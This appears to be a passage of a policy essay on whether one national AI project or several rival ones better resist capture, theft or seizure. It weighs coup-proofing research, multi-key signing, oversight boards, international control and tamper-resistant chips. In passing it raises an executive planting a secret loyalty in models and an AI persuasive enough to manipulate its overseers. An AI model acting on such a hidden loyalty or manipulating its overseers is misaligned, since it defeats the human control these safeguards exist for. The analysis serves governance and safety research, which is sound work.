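The trust is the main check on the founders. It chooses most of the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing gives trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. They would probably have to learn about an attempted capture from the company's managers or staff. If the trustees also decide by majority, three of the four current trustees, together with four founders, could choose the entire board. Seven people is a small group to hold that power even at one of several competing companies, and the risk would be greater at a single project with all frontier capability.

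Anthropic's structure determines who wins a vote, but OpenAI's directors won their vote and still lost control of the company. A trust-appointed board that dismissed Anthropic's founders might face a similar staff revolt. The employee shares give staff a little formal influence that doesn't depend on threatening to leave. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that these shares would break ties on some corporate issues. Even this protection would weaken if AI replaced most of the company's employees.

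### Rival armies

Rulers have often guarded against coups by keeping a second armed force outside the army's chain of command. Quinlivan, who studied this practice in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, argues that the second force needs weapons similar to the army's, special ties to the regime and enough strength near the capital to engage disloyal troops. It also has to believe that it can face them, but it doesn't have to be able to win a civil war. Saudi Arabia placed its National Guard between the capital and the regular army, whose bases are near the country's borders.

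The safeguard kept Iraq and Syria from using their full military strength, because so much of it went to protecting their rulers. Dividing chips and researchers among several AI projects could similarly slow a country's AI development.

Quinlivan chose regimes that had survived, so it is hard to know whether the second force saved them. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) also examined governments that fell. *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021) describes De Bruin's later book, which uses data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. She found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who have such counterweights, mainly because some soldiers resist rather than because plotters find it harder to coordinate. Members of a second force have good reason to resist because a new regime might disband them.

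Counterweights don't seem to discourage coup attempts, however. De Bruin found no fewer attempts where they existed, and an attempt was more likely in the year after a ruler created a new one. This increase followed the creation of militias and intelligence services, but De Bruin found no significant effect for presidential guards or militarised police. The reason for the increase may be that army officers resent a rival. But according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, De Bruin's data can't rule out that rulers create new forces when they already expect a coup.

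A counterweight can be worthwhile even if coup attempts increase. Suppose plotters attempt a coup in 4 per cent of years and half of them succeed, toppling the government in 2 per cent of years. If a second force cuts the success rate to 30 per cent, the government falls less often as long as attempts happen in fewer than 6.7 per cent of years. But De Bruin also found that coup attempts are more likely to turn into civil wars when a counterweight exists, so counting only successful coups overstates the safeguard's benefit.

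Other research is more pessimistic. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that such measures kept rulers in office longer but left the general risk of a coup high.

### Whether rival AI projects would do the same job

Rival AI companies meet some of Quinlivan's conditions. The leading three have nearly equal models and separate management. If somebody captured one company and used it to seize the state, the others would also have a motive to resist, because the new ruler might close or absorb them.

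But AI companies have no troops. A coup depends heavily on what officers believe about one another, so the most valuable thing the companies could do might be to tell officers that the message announcing the coup's success was false. They could do this only if their systems were in use across the armed forces before the coup began. Having three suppliers would offer little protection if the whole army took advice from one of them.

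Rival companies are a weaker check on the head of government. They also can't be relied on to support each other, as OpenAI's quick agreement with the Pentagon in 2026 showed. A company might similarly prefer signing a contract with a new regime to fighting it.

De Bruin's finding about new counterweights is a reason to be wary of plans to merge today's companies and divide the project later. If a government merged them and then wanted to create a competitor, the leaders of the established project might act before the new one caught up. The finding doesn't count against leaving the companies separate, because they already exist.

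All of this extrapolates far from the evidence. De Bruin studied traditional military coups, mostly in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States has. Her results are relevant to officers who seize a project, but much less relevant to an elected leader who dismantles checks from within or a director with a secretly loyal AI.

### Coup tools outside the project

Small groups might not need to capture any frontier project if capable models are available to everyone. The attackers who broke into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026 used at most eight AI agents. A faction with a free model might soon be able to shut down a city's communications or fake an order from a general, whether the country had one frontier project or several.

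This is a real danger, but disrupting a government is easier than replacing it. The plotters would still need officers and officials to accept their authority, and the people they were trying to fool could use similar models to detect fakes and restore communications. Forethought argues that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had access to the same capabilities. An insider with systems far better than anyone else's would have a much larger advantage.

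Wide access to AI gives less protection if attackers can exploit a new ability before defenders have fixed the weaknesses it reveals, and a few days of exposure might be enough for a coup. A single project could reduce this risk by giving defenders its newest hacking tools well before anyone else, since no competitor would be rushing to release an equivalent. Several companies could agree to do the same, but if one broke the agreement, all defenders would have less time to prepare.

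### More leaders who could try

Having several projects also means having several chief executives, any of whom might want to seize power. The earlier one-in-a-thousand estimate of the chance of capture applies only if someone would have to control all three companies. It is too low if controlling one would be enough to take over the state.

Let p be the chance that a given project's leader tries to capture it in a year, and q the chance that an attempt succeeds. If attempts are rare, the yearly risk with n projects is about n × p × q. If p is 1 per cent and the leader of a single project would succeed 30 per cent of the time, the risk is 0.3 per cent a year. If p stays the same, three projects are safer only if rivals reduce each leader's chance of success to below 10 per cent, and five are safer only if rivals reduce it to below 6 per cent.

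A reduction of that size seems plausible while the companies are nearly equal, because a leader who tried would face at least two others with comparable systems and a government that could use those systems. It is much less plausible if one company is far ahead. Its leader would have almost as good a chance of succeeding as the head of a single project, and each of the other companies might add some risk.

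Rivals might also make attempts rarer. Forethought suspects that many potential coup leaders are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. But De Bruin found that counterweights didn't reduce the number of attempts by soldiers, which is a reason for caution.

The objection applies mainly to project leaders. A country has one head of government and one set of armed forces however many AI companies it has, so dividing frontier AI development among three companies gives a president or a general more organisations to bring under control but no additional opportunity.

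## Arrangements meant to keep the defence and shrink the prize

Hadshar and Davidson think how AI projects are designed matters more than how many there are. A single project could be a monopoly run by a few people close to the president, or a closely watched organisation that trains models and leaves other companies to sell them. Several projects could be reckless competitors, or companies that need a central body's approval before they train anything much more capable.

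Working on design also has a practical advantage. One reader of Forethought's note pointed out that a president and a few close advisers would probably decide whether to merge the companies, but would leave the details to officials who are easier to reach and have more time to listen. However, Hadshar and Davidson expect good versions of both arrangements to go together, because both depend on a competent government. A government that can't regulate three companies probably can't run one project well either. The number of projects still matters, though. A later contributor to the same discussion thought two were probably better than one, and also better than six.

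The main proposals try to reduce what an attacker would gain without making an attack easier. Most of them protect more against capture than against theft or seizure.

### A project that only trains and tests

Forethought discusses a plan for a "Pre-Training Project" that would pre-train models, test them for catastrophic dangers, and do only the further training those two jobs require. More than five private companies would adapt the models, build products and compete to sell them. The project could not lobby politicians, charge monopoly prices or shape products for its own benefit. There would be no domestic race to cut corners on safety, because only the project could increase the computing power used in pre-training.

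Restricting the project to certain tasks and leaving other companies to build products on its models would make it less attractive to someone who wants money or political influence. It would also give skilled outsiders a reason to examine the models, since a company that found a secret loyalty would want to protect its customers. But a loyalty that nobody noticed would reach every company's products at once. The project would still keep the AI agents that do AI research, because the plan permits it to train them, and a captor would value exclusive use of those agents most. The plan acknowledges that it isn't yet clear whether anyone could reliably limit the project's power.

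The risk of theft depends on whether the companies hold copies of the weights. If each of five companies receives the weights and has a 10 per cent yearly risk of losing them, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent, before counting the project's own risk. The companies could instead adapt the models on the project's servers and never hold a copy. That would leave only one site to guard, but the project could watch the companies' work and cut them off. After a seizure, companies with their own copies could keep working, while those that depended on the project's servers would have to accept the new owner's terms.

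The division of labour would be hard to maintain. Developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning after pre-training, so companies that adapted the models on a large scale would be doing frontier training themselves.

### Selling access and older weights

Forethought also proposes two rules for a developer that is pulling ahead of its rivals, and a government could apply them to a sole project too. The developer would have to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. Effective computing power takes account of better methods as well as more chips, so it doubles when a new method halves the computation needed for a given result.

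The rule about weights limits the developer's lead in capability, so the lead in time depends on how fast capability grows. If effective computing power grows g-fold each year, buyers are log 10 ÷ log g years behind. That is one year with tenfold growth, but it would be four months if AI sped up research so much that growth became a thousandfold a year. At that speed, a rule that gave buyers year-old models would leave them a thousandfold behind.

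Both rules make capture less dangerous because the captor would face companies, courts and agencies with models nearly as good as the project's. After a seizure, buyers would keep any weights they already had, but the new owner could cut off online access immediately.

The effect on theft is mixed. In the earlier contest, an attacker had a 50 per cent chance of success against a single project with a prize of 100 and a defence of 25. If the attacker could buy a near-equivalent legally and the prize fell to 40, the chance would fall to 1 − √(25/40), or 21 per cent. But a rival state barred from buying would still value the prize at 100, and it could now steal the older weights from the worst-guarded buyer or distil the best models that the project sold online. A closed project would block both routes, but nobody outside it would have the means to check or resist it.

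### Rules for models used inside a company

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, warns that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the police and armed forces might come to depend entirely on a company that began only a few months ahead. The company might also keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons. One response would be to keep several companies level, but Cotra thinks that is hard to engineer and that a tighter race leaves less time to make AI safe. She is more interested in two legal requirements:

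- Companies would have to offer for sale any model they use internally.
- They would have to train their models to obey the law and not the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train in something different.

The sales rule addresses the period when developers use a model internally but outsiders have no access to it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice require developers to plan for the risks of internal use, but they don't give outsiders access to the models. The America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* warns that companies use their best models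 for months before outsiders learn of them, so government controls on known models don't cover them.

But developers spend part of those months finding out what a model can do. A strict sales rule would put hacking tools on the market before anyone had tested them. An exemption for testing would be sensible, but a captor could describe almost any internal use as a test. Selling access doesn't redistribute the chips, so a customer who can afford a hundred copies of a model would still be badly outmatched by a company running a million. Distillers would also gain access to every new model as soon as its developer began to use it.

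The rule would also give the government more power in a dispute. An order to withdraw a model from sale, like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, would force the company to stop using the model as well.

Training models to obey the law would protect better against a scheming chief executive, who would have to get past the models as well as the staff. It would do nothing against a thief, who could retrain the stolen copy. In a seizure, the models might refuse plainly illegal orders, but officials would probably bring legal papers to justify theirs. The hardest problem is who decides what the law requires. A commenter on Cotra's essay thought that partial or full nationalisation was more likely than a runaway company, and that the executive branch would then control the details of the models' values. The models might then follow whatever interpretation of the law the president's lawyers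 gave.

Cotra says a third party would have to verify compliance with both rules. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much power outside evaluators should have. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a model's deployment. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests. Even this power would do little against a captor who prefers not to release any models.

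### Several keys instead of one

A project could also require several people to agree before anyone trains, copies or deploys a frontier model. Suppose five people hold keys and any three of them must agree. Each has a 20 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. There are ten ways to have three corrupt holders, five ways to have four and one way to have five, so the chance of a corrupt majority is

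10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058.

The chance of misuse is about 6 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if one person holds the only key. Requiring more signatures makes misuse even less likely, but also makes it easier for corrupt holders to obstruct the project.

| Agreement needed | Chance that corrupt holders can approve an action | Chance that corrupt holders can block one |
|---|---|---|
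| The only holder | 20% | 20% |
| Three of five | 6% | 6% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 26% |
| All five | 0.03% | 67% |

A project can usually wait before it trains a new model, so a strict rule, such as requiring approval from four of five signatories, makes sense for training. The same rule would be dangerous for an emergency shutdown, because two corrupt signatories could keep the system running.

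The low figures depend on the holders being independent. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a corrupt executive fills all five seats with loyalists, and the rest of each holder's 20 per cent risk is independent of the others'. The chance of a corrupt majority is then about 11 per cent. If all the risk comes from the executive, the chance is 20 per cent, the same as with a single key holder.

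Dividing authority also makes matters worse if each holder is more likely than not to be corrupt. If each has a 60 per cent chance of being corrupt, a three-of-five rule fails 68 per cent of the time. Corruption might become that likely if the AI were persuasive enough to manipulate its overseers, which is one of the Harrises' worries about a national project.

It also does little to stop soldiers who can quickly round up three of the holders. Guarding against seizure requires holders in different places, preferably under different governments.

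### A board and its inspectors

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* would give an expert board this kind of authority over a US government project. The board would vote by supermajority before and after pre-training, before the project uses a model internally, and before a model gains access to more systems or data. At each checkpoint, technical staff would have to present a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptably low. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, though a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. Staff who disagreed with a decision could remain anonymous and have a surrogate argue for them.

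The checkpoint before internal use would help most against capture, because a leader would need the board's permission before replacing researchers with a new AI system. But the board would probably depend too much on the president. The proposal suggests copying the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Three is a majority of five, so a president could lawfully give allies control of ordinary votes. A rule requiring four votes would force those allies to persuade at least one member from outside their party.

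The proposal mostly leaves concentration of power out of its scope and limits the board to technical safety as far as possible. Board members might therefore have no authority to stop the project from using a safe model to spy on the opposition.

Saboteurs could also use the right to halt training, as the proposal acknowledges. Staff could instead request a pause, and internal reviewers would have to consider the request quickly, but that might be too slow in an emergency.

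Inspectors are a further security risk because any of them might leak. If 0.5 per cent of the people with the most sensitive access are leaking, as Dean assumed, a project with 100 such people has a 39 per cent chance of having at least one leaker. Adding 20 inspectors with the same access raises the chance to 45 per cent.

Some inspection plans would also create more copies of the weights. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes an American bill that would require developers to make available their weights and the software needed to run them. The NSA, which failed to protect its own hacking tools, would test the models. Inspectors could do much of their work over a monitored connection without receiving a copy, but they would then need a way to confirm that the project had connected them to the right model.

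### International control

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes dividing authority among nine founding governments: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what limits to put on its values, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision but would need at least five other founders to pass one.

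Decrypting the weights would also require six of the nine founders. Forethought suggests dividing the key among them with Shamir's Secret Sharing. In the simplest form of this method, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder receives one point on the line. Any two holders can combine their points to determine the line and find the key, but a single point is consistent with every possible key. A six-of-nine requirement would work the same way, using a curve that takes six points to determine.

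A spy who stole five governments' shares would learn nothing about the key. But chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, so the spy could attack a working data centre instead. The American army could also occupy the data centres in the United States while the models were running.

The shutdown switches are meant to deter seizure, but they also give saboteurs more targets. If each of nine switches independently had a 2 per cent chance of misuse each year, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in a year would be 17 per cent. Forethought also doubts that the United States would accept the switches. It suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. A government that seized the project would then still have its own chips, even if the other founders destroyed theirs.

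The plan is also meant to make theft less attractive to outsiders. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap access to the project's models, a share of its profits, and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would lose these benefits if they attacked a member. In the earlier contest, a foreign state could expect to gain 25 from trying to rob the single project. If it was certain to be caught, the threat of losing benefits worth more than 25 would deter it. If it had an even chance of escaping notice, the benefits would have to be worth more than 50.

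A larger membership could make secrets harder to keep. Klaus Fuchs, who passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union, had joined the project with the British mission. One participant in the discussion of Forethought's earlier note thought countries in a global project would probably pass what they learned to secret projects at home. One commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests limiting membership, requiring strong security from members and contractors, and giving founders only encrypted pieces of the weights.

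Intelsat's member governments voted in proportion to their use of the satellites, but COMSAT, a private company set up by the US government, managed the system for the first 15 years, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. The AGI project would similarly hire a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI to build its models, and votes among governments would not stop that company's chief executive from planting a secret loyalty in them. Still, nine governments that distrust one another would probably search harder for it than one government would.

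The 2026 plan's author still tentatively favours an international project but is more hesitant than before, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to produce AI with the right goals.

### Whether a powerful project would obey its limits

Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a powerful project would keep to its checks and balances, and their doubt applies to all these limits. Competition forces a company to keep selling its best models, but only policy would require a single project to do so, and a policy is easier to abandon. An expert board's order to halt would also need someone to enforce it.

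The best reply is to set the limits before the project becomes powerful and build them into something it can't change alone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a tamper-resistant processor to AI chips. The processor would check each job against a set of rules and could, for example, refuse to train a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety tests. The chips would accept new rules only if all or most of the parties to an agreement had signed them cryptographically. If a project leader dismissed the board, the chips would still enforce the old rules.

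The same technology could make access harder to withdraw. A project could send a model to other parties' chips, which would run it privately without letting anyone extract the weights or remove the safeguards, and the project could not take it back later. This would address the worry that access depends on the project's goodwill, but only for models already shared.

Aarne and Petrie focus mainly on agreements between countries. But they point out that whoever controls the AI systems of a largely automated army effectively controls the country, so hardware guarantees could also help protect civilian, democratic control at home.

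These chips would probably protect better against capture than against theft. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing a random sample of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If someone doctors n devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63 per cent for 1,000 doctored devices but 0.1 per cent for one. Breaking the rules on training would take many doctored devices, whereas extracting a model might take only one. To prevent theft, the designers would have to rely on other defences, such as a mechanism that disables a chip when somebody tampers with it.

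The reply has other weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie expect existing commercial security designs to fall short of what an international agreement would need. A country that makes its own chips could gradually replace the restricted ones, although other countries would have time to react. A project with superhuman AI might find flaws the designers missed. And if one president appointed everyone authorised to sign, the chips would enforce whatever that president wanted.

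Convincing prototypes of the chips would also take about 18 months of concerted work, according to an estimate cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, and manufacturers would then have to produce the chips in large numbers. A government that merged its AI companies now and promised to add the restrictions later would depend on the project's leaders to accept the new chips, and by then those leaders might be strong enough to refuse.
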